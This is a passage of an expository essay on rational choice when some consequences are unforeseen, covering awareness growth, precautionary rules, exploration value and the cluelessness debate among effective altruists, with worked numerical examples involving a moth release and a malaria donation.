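Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, builds this kind of memory into its updating rule. The theory comes from AI alignment research and is for learners whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that ordinary Bayesian learning theory suits such learners poorly because it commonly assumes that the prior gives the true environment some probability, but an agent that is part of the world can't step outside it to reason about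 it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability functions that describes only part of the environment. For example, "every second digit is 1" allows any pattern in the other digits, including one that no program could produce. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, and can learn to use the pattern in every second digit without a correct model of the rest. It still needs at least one true partial hypothesis about something that matters to its choice.

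## How should one choose when some consequences may be unforeseen?

The conservationist may not have even a partial hypothesis about the unlisted effects of releasing the moth. But she can suspect that there are some and try to give them a probability and a utility.

### A utility for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, extend their earlier theory to an agent who expects to make discoveries. They add one item, "none of the above", to the list of consequences. A state again specifies what each available act would lead to. If there are two drugs, and each can succeed, fail or do something unlisted, there are nine states. Four of these can be fully described, and the other five involve at least one unlisted consequence.

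Karni and Vierø want to derive the agent's attitude to the unlisted consequence from her choices, so somebody must be able to settle every bet she is offered. Nobody could deliver an unlisted consequence in a state where nothing new is discovered. But someone could promise her "whatever new consequence we discover, if we discover one", and they let her rank such promises.

Her preferences must then satisfy a version of the usual axioms for expected utility. They must be complete and transitive. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not reverse her preference between them. No option can be so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. An axiom specific to this setting requires that her ranking of what she might get if something unlisted happens not depend on what she would get if nothing unlisted does. Karni and Vierø prove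 that an agent who meets these conditions acts as if she had a probability for every state and a utility for the unlisted consequence.

One could infer both numbers from the conservationist's bets. If she would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the release has an unlisted outcome, her probability for one is 0.05. Suppose something unlisted has happened, and she is indifferent between two offers. One is the worst listed outcome, with utility −10, for certain. The other is a 10% chance of the unlisted outcome and a 90% chance of the best listed one, with utility 100. Her utility for the unlisted outcome is then −1,000, because 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 100 = −10.

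In the moth decision, if an unlisted outcome has probability p, the listed columns contribute (1 − p) × 56 instead of 56. She should then release the moth only if the expected loss, given that an unlisted outcome occurs, is less than (1 − p) × 56/p.

| Chance of an unlisted outcome | Contribution of the listed columns | Largest expected loss at which release is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55.4 | 5,544 |
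| 5% | 53.2 | 1,064 |
| 10% | 50.4 | 504 |
| 20% | 44.8 | 224 |

At a 5% chance and a utility of −1,000, releasing the moth has an expected utility of 3.2, so she should release it, though only narrowly, and at a 10% chance she should not.

Karni and Vierø's agent assigns a single utility to all unlisted consequences, whichever act leads to them, so acts can differ in how likely they are to produce a surprise but not in how bad the surprise would be. This is a serious limitation here because an unforeseen effect of releasing a living insect could be much worse than an unforeseen effect of pulling up plants. Steele and Stefánsson avoid this problem by giving each act its own outcome in the "??" column.

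### Where the utility could come from

Bets could show what utility the conservationist has assigned, but not what it should be. Karni and Vierø interpret this utility as an emotional attitude. An agent who finds the unknown exciting may choose a new drug over an old one that is more likely to work, and a fearful agent may do the opposite.

Steele and Stefánsson think the number should usually come from evidence about similar cases. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried anything on the scale needed to counter climate change. A policy-maker might expect solar radiation management to do more good than harm in every case she can describe and still reject it. She could justify this by pointing out that the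 unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems.

She can also apply this reasoning to part of the table. If one listed outcome is severe smog, she can divide it into "severe smog and no other change" and "severe smog and something else", and consider how much worse she expects the second to be. But if she suspects that every outcome on her list varies in some respect she has never thought of, she has no fully described case to compare the others with.

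*Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) reports a leading scientist's view that solar geoengineering is a serious option for cooling the planet. If no known risk rules it out, the decision depends even more on how one weighs the unknown risks. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* stresses that many gaps in knowledge remain.

The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can value some unknown outcomes at all. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. If you care about what parenthood would feel like, and you can only learn this by having a child, you have no basis for comparing it with remaining childless. At most, you can ask how much you value discovering what it is like.

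Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what the possible experiences are. But they argue that she can still estimate how she would value them if she knew more, partly by observing people who have had children. They call relying on a general taste for surprise "a far last resort", because it means evaluating her feelings about not having known the outcome instead of the outcome itself.

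They seem right about the moth, since the conservationist's enjoyment of surprises doesn't affect what happens to native plants. Paul's doubts are also weaker here than for parenthood, because other people can give the conservationist a full description of ecological damage.

A record of past surprises can still be a poor guide. Suppose the conservationist finds 20 unforeseen results of earlier releases. Fifteen were harmless, four were worth −1,000 and one was worth −20,000. They average −1,200, so with a 5% chance of an unlisted outcome she should not release the moth. If she leaves out the worst case because it involved a toad rather than an insect, the average is about −210 and she should go ahead. Steele and Stefánsson recommend comparing similar cases, such as career changes with other career changes, over adopting a general rule that surprises are always bad. But narrower comparisons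 are more likely to leave out the rare disaster that matters most.

### Trusting a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson's advice to consider how one would judge the outcome with greater awareness rests on a principle they call Awareness Reflection. Suppose an agent predicts that between now and some later time, the only thing that will happen is that she becomes aware of more. Her credence in a proposition now should then equal the credence she expects to have at that time. In symbols,

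P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

where P is her present credence function and the condition P⁺ is that her more aware credences will be given by the function P⁺. If she now thinks that becoming more aware would on average make her less confident that the moth will eat the cactus, she should already be less confident.

Their argument for the principle is a Dutch book. Suppose an ecologist is about to tell the conservationist about possibilities she has missed. She thinks there is a 50% chance that this will lower her credence in success to 0.4. But even on the assumption that it will, her credence in success is now 0.6. A bookmaker can offer her two bets that she considers fair:

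- For 60 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if the moth eats the cactus, with a full refund if her credence does not fall to 0.4.
- For 10 cents, a side bet that pays 20 cents if her credence does fall to 0.4.

If her credence doesn't fall, she gets the refund and loses 10 cents on the side bet. If it falls, she will accept 40 cents for the ticket, so she loses 20 cents on the ticket and gains 10 on the side bet. Either way, she is 10 cents worse off.

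This argument doesn't require her to know what the ecologist will say, but she does have to know which credences she might end up with and trust her future judgment. Steele and Stefánsson exclude cases in which drugs or an overwhelming experience would change how she thinks. If she cannot say what credences she might come to hold, the principle places no constraint on her.

Awareness Reflection is much weaker than reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who has a credence of 0.4 in sunny weather, 0.4 in cloudy weather and 0.2 in some other weather. She expects that once she has identified the other weather, her credence will be 0.6 in either sunny or cloudy weather and 0.2 in the other of those two, and she thinks both outcomes equally likely. She satisfies Awareness Reflection because her expected credence in each is still 0.4, even though she is certain that their ratio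 will change. Like Pettigrew's Dutch book argument, Awareness Reflection allows almost any change if an opposite change balances it.

Steele and Stefánsson also defend a version for preferences. If the conservationist expects that greater awareness alone would make her prefer to carry on by hand, she should prefer that now. Otherwise she would be willing to pay to stop her better-informed self from cancelling the release. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses reflection principles that satisfy both versions to study when an agent should spend time clarifying her values before choosing.

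### Exploring for what one can't foresee

A surprise can teach the conservationist something that improves her later choices, but so far she has treated it only as an outcome. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) includes this learning in a model of an agent who acts repeatedly and has credences about what causes what.

Suppose a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects fewer snakes, but people start breeding them for the money, some escape, and the number of cobras rises. No causal model he had considered can explain this, so he has to revise his beliefs. Now suppose a tribe performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. It never skips a day, so it never sees evidence against its belief. An agent can therefore remain wrong forever if the act that looks best to her never produces evidence against her beliefs.

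To describe an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete, Halpern and colleagues add two quantities. One is ξ(a), her probability that act a will lead to something none of her models can explain. The other is v*, her estimate of what it would be worth to make such a discovery, including its effect on her later choices. The value of an act is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its expected value if nothing inexplicable happens).

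The expected value in brackets includes future choices, with later utility counting for less than present utility.

Suppose each morning with the ritual is worth 9 to the tribe, and utility loses a tenth of its value for each day of delay. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90. The tribe believes a missed ritual would mean one day without sunlight, so skipping today and resuming tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If there is a 10% chance that skipping would reveal something inexplicable, and one uneventful attempt would rule this out, skipping is worth 0.1v* + 0.9 × 81. This is more than 90 only if v* is above 171, nearly twice what the tribe expects from performing the ritual forever. If the ritual were worth only 1 a day, v* would only have to be above 19. Exploration is therefore most attractive when the familiar options are poor, as Halpern and colleagues point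 out.

Like Karni and Vierø's utility for the unlisted, v* is the same number for every act. But how one makes a discovery can matter as much as what one discovers. The conservationist could find out that the moth eats native plants by watching it in a greenhouse or by releasing it across the country. Either way she would learn the same fact, but only the release would destroy the plants.

Discoveries also make plans go out of date. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, shows that an agent who expects to become more aware can't make a complete plan that is sure to remain the best. She has to plan using estimates of her future preferences. After a discovery, she may revise her plan and still think the original was right given what she was aware of at the time. Such an agent has a reason to value flexibility.

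### When a trial is worth its cost

How much this flexibility is worth depends on whether she would notice a problem and whether she could still do anything about it. Suppose a harmful unlisted outcome has probability p and would cause a loss of L. She can run a trial or monitor the release, which has a total cost of c. The chance that this would reveal the problem is d, and if it did, she could avoid a fraction k of the loss. The precaution increases the expected value of her decision by

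p × d × k × L − c.

It is worth adding if this is positive. Because d and k are multiplied, monitoring reduces the damage only if she can act on what she finds, and being able to reverse an act helps only if she notices the damage.

Suppose p is 0.05, and a greenhouse trial costs 10 and has an 80% chance of revealing the problem. If it does, she can cancel the release, so k is 1. Releasing immediately is worth 53.2 − 0.05L, while running the trial and releasing only if it reveals no problem is worth 43.2 − 0.01L.

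- If L is below 250, she should release the moth immediately.
- If L is between 250 and 4,320, she should run the trial.
- If L is above 4,320, she should carry on by hand, because even the remaining 1% chance of disaster is too high.

Without the trial, she would have to abandon the release once L exceeded 1,064. The trial therefore makes her more willing to try something new, and it also protects her from harm.

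Monitoring an open release would be less useful. By the time she noticed the damage, the moths might have spread so far that she could avoid only 10% of it. In that case, when L is 1,000, monitoring would save an average of 4, which would not justify a cost of 10.

The value of d is hard to estimate because it concerns a problem she has not thought of. Filling the greenhouse with many kinds of plants instead of just cacti would raise d, but a one-season trial would still miss damage that takes ten years to appear. She should therefore design the trial to test for more than the effects on her list.

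Waiting can also be riskier than acting. The total cost of the trial might rise to 45 if the cactus spread enough before the results came in. With L at 1,000, the trial would then be worth −1.8 and the immediate release 3.2. In general, waiting is worse than acting when it costs more than the information is likely to save. This can easily happen if the damage from waiting is permanent or the trial is unlikely to find the problem.

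Both considerations matter for solar radiation management. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* divides research on stratospheric aerosol injection, which uses sulphate particles, into stages with decision points between them. It starts with existing evidence, moves on to small outdoor experiments, and then tests how particles spread around the world. These stages would take 10 to 22 years if they ran one after another. The planet could keep warming in the meantime, and Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that the technique may be one of very few that could lower temperatures quickly enough to affect climate risks in the next few decades.

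Reflective estimates that the two experimental stages would reduce uncertainty about cooling by about 25% and 66%. But that uncertainty is already on the list of possibilities. The roadmap's final stage is to begin cooling and watch for unexpected effects, some of which may appear only at that scale, when stopping could be difficult. A Royal Society report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Royal Society report geoengineering is a really bad idea* (2025) warns that nobody would know at the start how long a deployment had to last. Even if people can switch the technology off, they may not be able to do so safely whenever they like.

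### Precaution without a number

The formula for a trial's value requires probabilities that the conservationist may not have. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue that in that case she should use a rule of thumb to exclude some options before she calculates expected utilities.

The precautionary principle is a family of such rules. A well-known version from 1998 calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Some economists defend it as a reminder that waiting for information has value, which a complete calculation would include anyway. Grant and Quiggin defend it because they think no calculation can be complete. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based on known risks will systematically favour poorly understood options.

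Their agent learns from experience that she overlooks things. Each time she has become aware of something new, she has found that "there are possibilities I am unaware of" was true beforehand, and she has never found it false. Under the strong form of their rule, she should reject every plan that is open to unfavourable surprises if she has an option that is not open to any surprises.

This is too strict, because it rules out even studying the problem. A study might reveal a hazard that stops the project, and she would then have paid for the study and gained nothing. Grant and Quiggin propose a modified form that permits a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss, and if the expected gain when there is no surprise is greater than the most she could lose when there is one.

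Suppose a study of the moth costs 10 and is certain to reveal any serious hazard. She gains 56 − 10 = 46 if it finds nothing and loses 10 if it finds a hazard. Because the possible gain exceeds the possible loss, the average result is positive as long as a hazard is less likely than not. She can therefore justify the study without a precise probability. But this assumes that the study finds every hazard. If it can miss some, she could lose more than 10.

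Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that, judged by the agent's own model, the rule can never improve her expected result and will often make it worse. Only an observer who is aware of more possibilities, or the agent herself later, can see what she gained by following it. Her reason for adopting it has to come from how her models have performed in the past. *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, also by Grant and Quiggin, later provided axioms for this way of choosing.

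The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, since regulation and inaction carry risks too. Grant and Quiggin reply that their rule applies only when there is a secure option. This condition makes the rule consistent but greatly limits its use. A thriving cactus could also have unforeseen effects. If carrying on by hand has a 1% chance of an equally bad unlisted outcome, the largest loss at which the release is worthwhile rises from 1,064 to 1,330. If both options have the same chance of it, the unlisted outcomes cancel out and she should release the moth however bad they might be. Leaving the climate to warm is not a secure option either, so the rule does not apply to solar radiation management.

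The principle works better as a way to assign the burden of proof. Suppose a developer would profit from a project, while the public would bear any damage. If the regulator approves projects unless someone has shown that they are harmful, the developer has no reason to pay for a study, which could only lead to rejection. If the regulator rejects projects that nobody has studied, the developer has to pay for a study to have any chance of approval. This seems the strongest part of Grant and Quiggin's case, because putting the burden on the developer makes it more likely that someone will look for the missing possibilities before it is too late.

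### Commitments that allow for later discoveries

Keeping one's options open can be a disadvantage when other people respond to what one is committed to. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses this problem for future AI systems, which might rush to make commitments before they have thought of everything relevant. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have been best to adopt at the outset, even if later evidence makes a different act look better. When an open-minded updateless agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset, then follows the plan that would have been best given that probability.

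The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Alice's opponent can predict what she will do. If she is committed to going straight, an ordinary opponent will swerve. But she sees her opponent going straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents never swerve. Her payoff is -10 for a crash and -1 for swerving, so an open-minded Alice swerves if she thinks she should have given such opponents a prior probability of more than 1/10.

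Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other, and one hasn't considered that her opponent might be the kind who never swerves. If he keeps going, she may think of this possibility and swerve. An ordinary opponent who foresees this can keep going on purpose to make her swerve. She could prevent this by ignoring any new idea that others could exploit, but then she would crash into an opponent who really never swerves. The Center on Long-Term Risk proves that an agent can't always avoid both problems, and it prefers an agent that others can sometimes exploit.

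## Does unawareness of distant consequences leave altruists without grounds for choice?

The conservationist cares only about weeds and pests, so most of what her moths might eventually cause does not matter to her. An impartial altruist cares about all of it, because she gives similar benefits and harms equal weight whether they happen to her neighbour, a chicken or someone born in 10,000 years.

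DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that an altruist who is unaware of some distant consequences can't justify preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni addresses the argument to effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays, none of which significantly changed the minds of the judges, who included DiGiovanni.

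### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. To be justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds, an altruist needs reason to expect that she would give A the higher expected value if she could add up all the possible consequences of both.
2. If her understanding of those consequences is coarse enough, she has no good reason to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or the same.
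3. Because many consequences have never occurred to her, or only in outline, her understanding of any two acts is that coarse.

"Expect" is meant loosely here. A rough weighing of the possibilities would be enough, and she doesn't have to know what the sum would be.

To take the expected value of each act, an altruist must assign values to hypotheses such as "humans settle other planets". That hypothesis covers futures in which trillions of people live well, futures in which they keep trillions of animals in misery, and futures nobody has imagined. She could give it a value of 10 or −10, and neither her values nor her evidence would determine which is right. Savage's axioms don't help, since she could satisfy them with either number.

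An altruist might instead trust her intuition, as people do when they eat a sandwich without ruling out every way it could kill them. DiGiovanni accepts relying on intuition for everyday choices, because people understand sandwiches and have eaten thousands of them. Skilled forecasters also do better than chance on questions such as when a war will end. But those questions depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, and the forecasters eventually learn the answers, whereas nobody has ever checked a forecast of an act's total consequences.

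Past judgments about distant consequences give little reason for confidence. An altruist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. More recently, campaigners have told people that farm animals are intelligent, which could lead those people to replace meat from large animals with meat from a greater number of small ones. Early warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged people to found companies that build it.

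### Comparing ranges of value

DiGiovanni's measure, unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV), is a range instead of a single number. In a simplified version, the altruist considers every assignment of probabilities and values to her hypotheses, including a catch-all, that her evidence and principles allow. Under an assignment p, the expected value of act a is

EV_p(a) = sum over hypotheses h of p(h | a) × v_p(h),

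where v_p(h) is the average value of the futures that h covers. The act's UEV runs from the lowest of these expected values to the highest. One act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every assignment, as in the simple rule for sets of probabilities described earlier.

Suppose a donor can pay for malaria nets or support a campaign against nuclear weapons, and her evidence allows two assignments.

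| | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | −40 | 60 | −40 to 60 |
| Nuclear campaign | 10 | 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Malaria nets with a bonus worth 5 | −35 | 65 | −35 to 65 |

The campaign is better by 50 under assignment 1, and the nets are better by 40 under assignment 2, so neither act is better overall. The bonus, like the conservationist's grant for carrying on by hand, is too small to change that.

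Two acts can have overlapping ranges and still be comparable. The nets with the bonus have almost the same range as the nets without it, but they are better by 5 under both assignments. DiGiovanni's conclusion therefore depends on real choices being like the one between the nets and the campaign, where the two acts have different unknown effects.

An act's range of expected values can include zero even when the act seems much more likely to help than to harm. Suppose a project to keep AI under human control shifts 10 percentage points of probability from a future ruled by AI to one ruled by benevolent people, and 1 point to one ruled by malevolent people. If rule by benevolent people is between 1 and 100 units better than rule by AI, and rule by malevolent people is between 1 and 100 units worse, the project's expected value is between 0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.9 and 0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 1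 = 9.99.

Andreas Mogensen's earlier paper *Maximal Cluelessness* raised a similar problem. It assumed that indirect effects are important and adopted the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability function. Mogensen argued that many priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to reconcile with these assumptions.

### Do unknown benefits and harms cancel out?

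A common reply is that the donor can ignore effects she can't foresee, because they are as likely to be good as bad. This is plausible for some effects. If she helps a stranger across the road, she delays a few drivers and may change which children they later conceive. She has no reason to think this will make the future better or worse.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes such cases from complex cluelessness, in which someone has some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects are better than another's, other reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. DiGiovanni thinks unawareness puts altruists in this position.

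Suppose the donor at first treats the unknown effects of the nets as balanced. Then she realises that the children she saves will eat animals, some of which will have suffered on farms. This could mean she has been too optimistic and that other harms remain undiscovered. But she may also have found the main harm already, in which case the remaining surprises are more likely to be good. The unknown effects stay balanced only if these two inferences are equally strong, and she has no reason to think they are.

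This does not show that she was wrong to treat the effects as balanced before the discovery. Someone can expect an estimate to change without knowing in which direction. But real altruists have already made many such discoveries, so they have some information about what they tend to miss.

One might answer that an altruist who learns how her list is biased can correct her estimate, for example by lowering it if most of the effects she overlooked in the past were harmful. Steele and Stefánsson's principle of Awareness Reflection supports lowering the estimate if she expects greater awareness to lower it on average. DiGiovanni replies that the evidence suggests corrections in different directions and that their overall effect is unclear, which does not mean it is zero.

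For example, past surprises might justify lowering the estimated value of the nets by 10 to 50, while evidence that people notice dangers more easily than benefits might justify raising it by 5 to 60. The overall correction could then be anywhere from −45 to 50, so she can't tell whether to raise or lower her estimate. But if the second correction were 60 to 80, the overall correction would be 10 to 70, and she would know to raise it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strong the evidence is in each case, and DiGiovanni has to show that it is never strong enough to settle a real choice.

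### Must credences be sharp?

The donor's ranges would each reduce to a single number if rationality required a single probability for every proposition. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* discusses an argument for this requirement by the philosopher Adam Elga. In Elga's example, someone offers you two bets on a claim, one right after the other. On the first, you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. On the second, you win $15 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if your credence in the claim spans 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of the first bet ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of the second from −$7.50 to $10. Either bet could have a negative expected value, so you may refuse both.

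You can avoid the mistake by treating the two choices as one plan, as with the conservationist's grant. Sahlin and Weirich defend maxmin expected utility against Elga's objection.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which credences the donor should have. She could adopt assignment 1 and choose the campaign, or adopt assignment 2 and choose the nets, and both assignments are sharp. A Bayesian who thinks rationality leaves the prior open would say that the donor's credences justify either choice, so the argument that unawareness leaves her without grounds for choice fails at its second premise. DiGiovanni thinks the choice is arbitrary if she has no more reason to adopt one assignment than the other. This seems to be the deepest disagreement in the debate, and betting arguments can't resolve it because they test only whether credences are consistent.

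### When is a best guess good enough?

If the donor can trust her judgment about a sandwich but not about the total consequences of her donation, there must be a point where she should stop trusting it. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) explores this with a story about a train whose stations are increasingly realistic decisions. At the first, pressing a button is certain to cause human extinction, and the passengers assume that extinction would be bad. At the next, they can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. Much later, they can try to convince the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

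Not pressing the button seems clearly better than pressing it. Stopping the AI is less certain to help, because humanity might survive the attack and be better prepared for the next one, but this possibility seems too small to change the decision. Such effects are harder to dismiss in the case of the nuclear station, where the warning might draw attention away from greater dangers or make the government more ready to retaliate.

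Buhler concludes that an altruist can sometimes have a justified preference, at least in artificial cases. DiGiovanni accepts that this might be true if we had much more evidence. A commenter on the story objects that the button's description already includes its long-term effects, information real altruists lack.

The lack of a precise boundary doesn't refute DiGiovanni, just as the lack of one between being bald and having hair doesn't show that nobody is bald. But his conclusion covers every realistic choice, so a realistic choice close enough to the AI case would be a counterexample. Buhler doesn't offer one and leaves open whether any exists.

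### Preferences by degree

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to requiring unanimity among the assignments. If an act is worth between −1 and 99 and the alternative is worth exactly 0, a slight change in which assignments count as reasonable could raise the lower limit from −1 to 1, and the act would go from incomparable to clearly better. Vinding thinks the altruist's preference should instead come in degrees. One measure he suggests is the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In this example the degree rises only from 49/50 = 0.98 to 50/49 = 1.02.

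The nets have a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 50, and the campaign has a midpoint of 15 and a half-width of 5. The degree is therefore (10 − 15)/(50 + 5), or about −0.09, which slightly favours the campaign.

Jesse Clifton, a researcher and one of the judges, objects that this ranking can depend on consequences that are the same whichever act she chooses. In Vinding's example with four assignments, act A has the higher midpoint. Adding the same background consequences to both acts, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four assignments, removes this advantage.

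| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Act A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Act B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Vinding answers that the altruist compares total outcomes, which include the background, and that the unanimity rule has worse implications. The problem still seems serious for an impartial altruist, because almost everything in the universe is background to her choice. Whether she should buy nets could depend on the welfare of beings she can't affect in a distant galaxy.

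DiGiovanni raises the different worry that the limits of the ranges are too vague for the altruist to tell which midpoint is higher. Vinding thinks she sometimes can, because the evidence for some strategies, such as saving resources for later, is stronger than the evidence against them. DiGiovanni doubts this, since saving could also have large side effects, such as encouraging others to postpone urgent work.

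### Tossing a coin between two acts

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026), which won first prize, accepts ranges of value but argues that some preferences are justified anyway. Suppose act A is worth 100 under one assignment and 0 under another, act B is worth the reverse, and act C is worth 40 under both. No two of these acts are comparable. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 50 under both assignments, so an altruist who accepts the unanimity rule should prefer the coin toss to C.

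This is a good reply to the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it is hard to use because the donor has to know that C is not the best act on any reasonable assignment. Thornley proposed testing this by comparing an act with slight variants on either side of it, but conceded in the comments on the essay that the test doesn't work. If a donation does good in proportion to its size, giving $5.01 is better than giving $5.00. If it does harm, giving $4.99 is better, so giving $5.00 is never the only best option. But this doesn't rule out giving $5.00, because tossing a coin between $4.99 and $5.01 has the same expected value.

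Even if the donor could rule out C, she would still have no preference between A and B. Thornley suggests choosing an act that is the single best on at least one assignment. According to Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton considers this very weak support for an act, since the act could be terrible on another assignment. He also questions whether someone with imprecise values has to prefer the coin toss.

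### Setting some consequences aside

The donor could also base her choice only on the consequences she isn't clueless about, an approach called bracketing. If she is confident that nets save children and clueless about all their other effects, she buys the nets. She doesn't have to claim that the other effects cancel out, because she suspends judgment about them and leaves them out of the decision.

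*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (Kokko 2026) defends this approach by arguing that only consequences we know something about can give us reasons to act. On this view, other consequences are as irrelevant to a decision as events we can't influence. This would be convincing if the donor knew nothing about the distant effects of her donation. But DiGiovanni claims that she has conflicting information about them, and it is less clear why she should ignore that.

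Aitchison (2026), in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, similarly argues that altruists should begin with the reasons for and against a particular act instead of an estimate of its total effect. For a £1,000 donation to a malaria charity, he lists the cost to the donor as a modest reason against, the benefit to a child and the child's family as a strong reason in favour, and the suffering of animals the child may eat as a reason against that may be very large, though nobody knows its weight. He accepts that we may remain clueless about the overall answer. DiGiovanni denies only that the balance of reasons favours donating, not that there are reasons to donate, so the two may nearly agree on this case.

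The answer bracketing gives depends on how the donor groups the consequences. If she puts the children in one group and everything else in another, she is clueless about the second group, so she sets that group aside and should donate. A commenter on Aitchison's essay points out that she could instead put the animals those children will eat in the first group and everything else, including the children, in the second. She would again be clueless about the second group, but she shouldn't donate. She can't dismiss this grouping as far-fetched, since children who survive can be expected to eat animals.

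The altruist can avoid arbitrary groups by starting with individual people. In bottom-up bracketing, she works out which act is better for each person, ignores everyone for whom this is unclear, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest group for which one act is clearly better overall. Suppose the table shows how much better or worse off three people would be if she chose A instead of B.

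| | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Bob | 10 | −5 |
| Cat | −5 | 10 |
| All three | 4 | 4 |

Top-down bracketing favours A, because the three people together gain 4 under both assignments. Bottom-up bracketing favours B, because Ann is the only person for whom the answer is clear. Aldred and Tremlett describe a prize-winning essay that defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people and that only Ann has a complaint. That is a coherent view of fairness but an odd one for someone who wants to do the most good, since she would choose B while knowing that A has the higher total.

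The bottom-up version also depends on how the altruist identifies people. Mogensen imagines her using the name "Twiggy" for whoever would have a certain level of welfare if she chose B. She could then be certain that A would be worse for Twiggy, even if it isn't clearly worse for anyone she could otherwise name. Bracketing also might not lead to a decision. DiGiovanni thinks a malaria donation is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others, which would leave the donor clueless about how to balance their claims.

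### What does impartiality require?

A critique selected for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) argues that impartiality doesn't require an altruist to consider every possible consequence. A judge is impartial if she is competent, careful and free from bias, even though she considers only the case before her. In welfare economics, a ranking is impartial if it stays the same when people swap places, so that it doesn't matter who receives a benefit. An altruist could meet both standards while comparing only the effects she can foresee.

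These standards describe how to treat the people under consideration, but not whom to consider. An altruist who meets these standards can truthfully say that she has compared the foreseeable effects fairly. If she also claims that her donation will probably make the world better overall, her claim covers the unforeseeable effects too, and DiGiovanni's argument applies. The objection therefore works for altruists who want to make only the first claim, but many effective altruists want to make the second as well.

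### Reasons that remain

DiGiovanni accepts that, on his view, impartial altruism alone can't tell us whether donating to an effective charity is better than torturing one's friends and family. Many people will take this as proof that one of his premises is false. He replies that other values forbid the torture, and that our certainty that it's wrong doesn't come from adding up consequences across the universe. His argument doesn't challenge those values, so someone who accepts it still has reason to be honest, keep promises and care for the people close to her. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he suggests that refusing to do something intuitively evil needs much weaker justification than trying to do good.

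These other reasons complicate the proposal to simply ignore unawareness. In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) considers the thought that if the argument is right, altruists have no good reason to choose one act over another, so they may as well assume it is wrong. But even if the argument is right, someone choosing between caring for a sick parent and moving abroad to work for a charity still has a strong reason to stay. To bet that the argument is wrong, she would have to decide how much the possible benefits of the charity work count against that reason.

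The proposal is more attractive when her other values don't favour either option, as may happen when she is choosing between two honest charities. She then loses nothing by choosing the option she guesses is best, although if DiGiovanni is right, she has no grounds for expecting that option to do more good.
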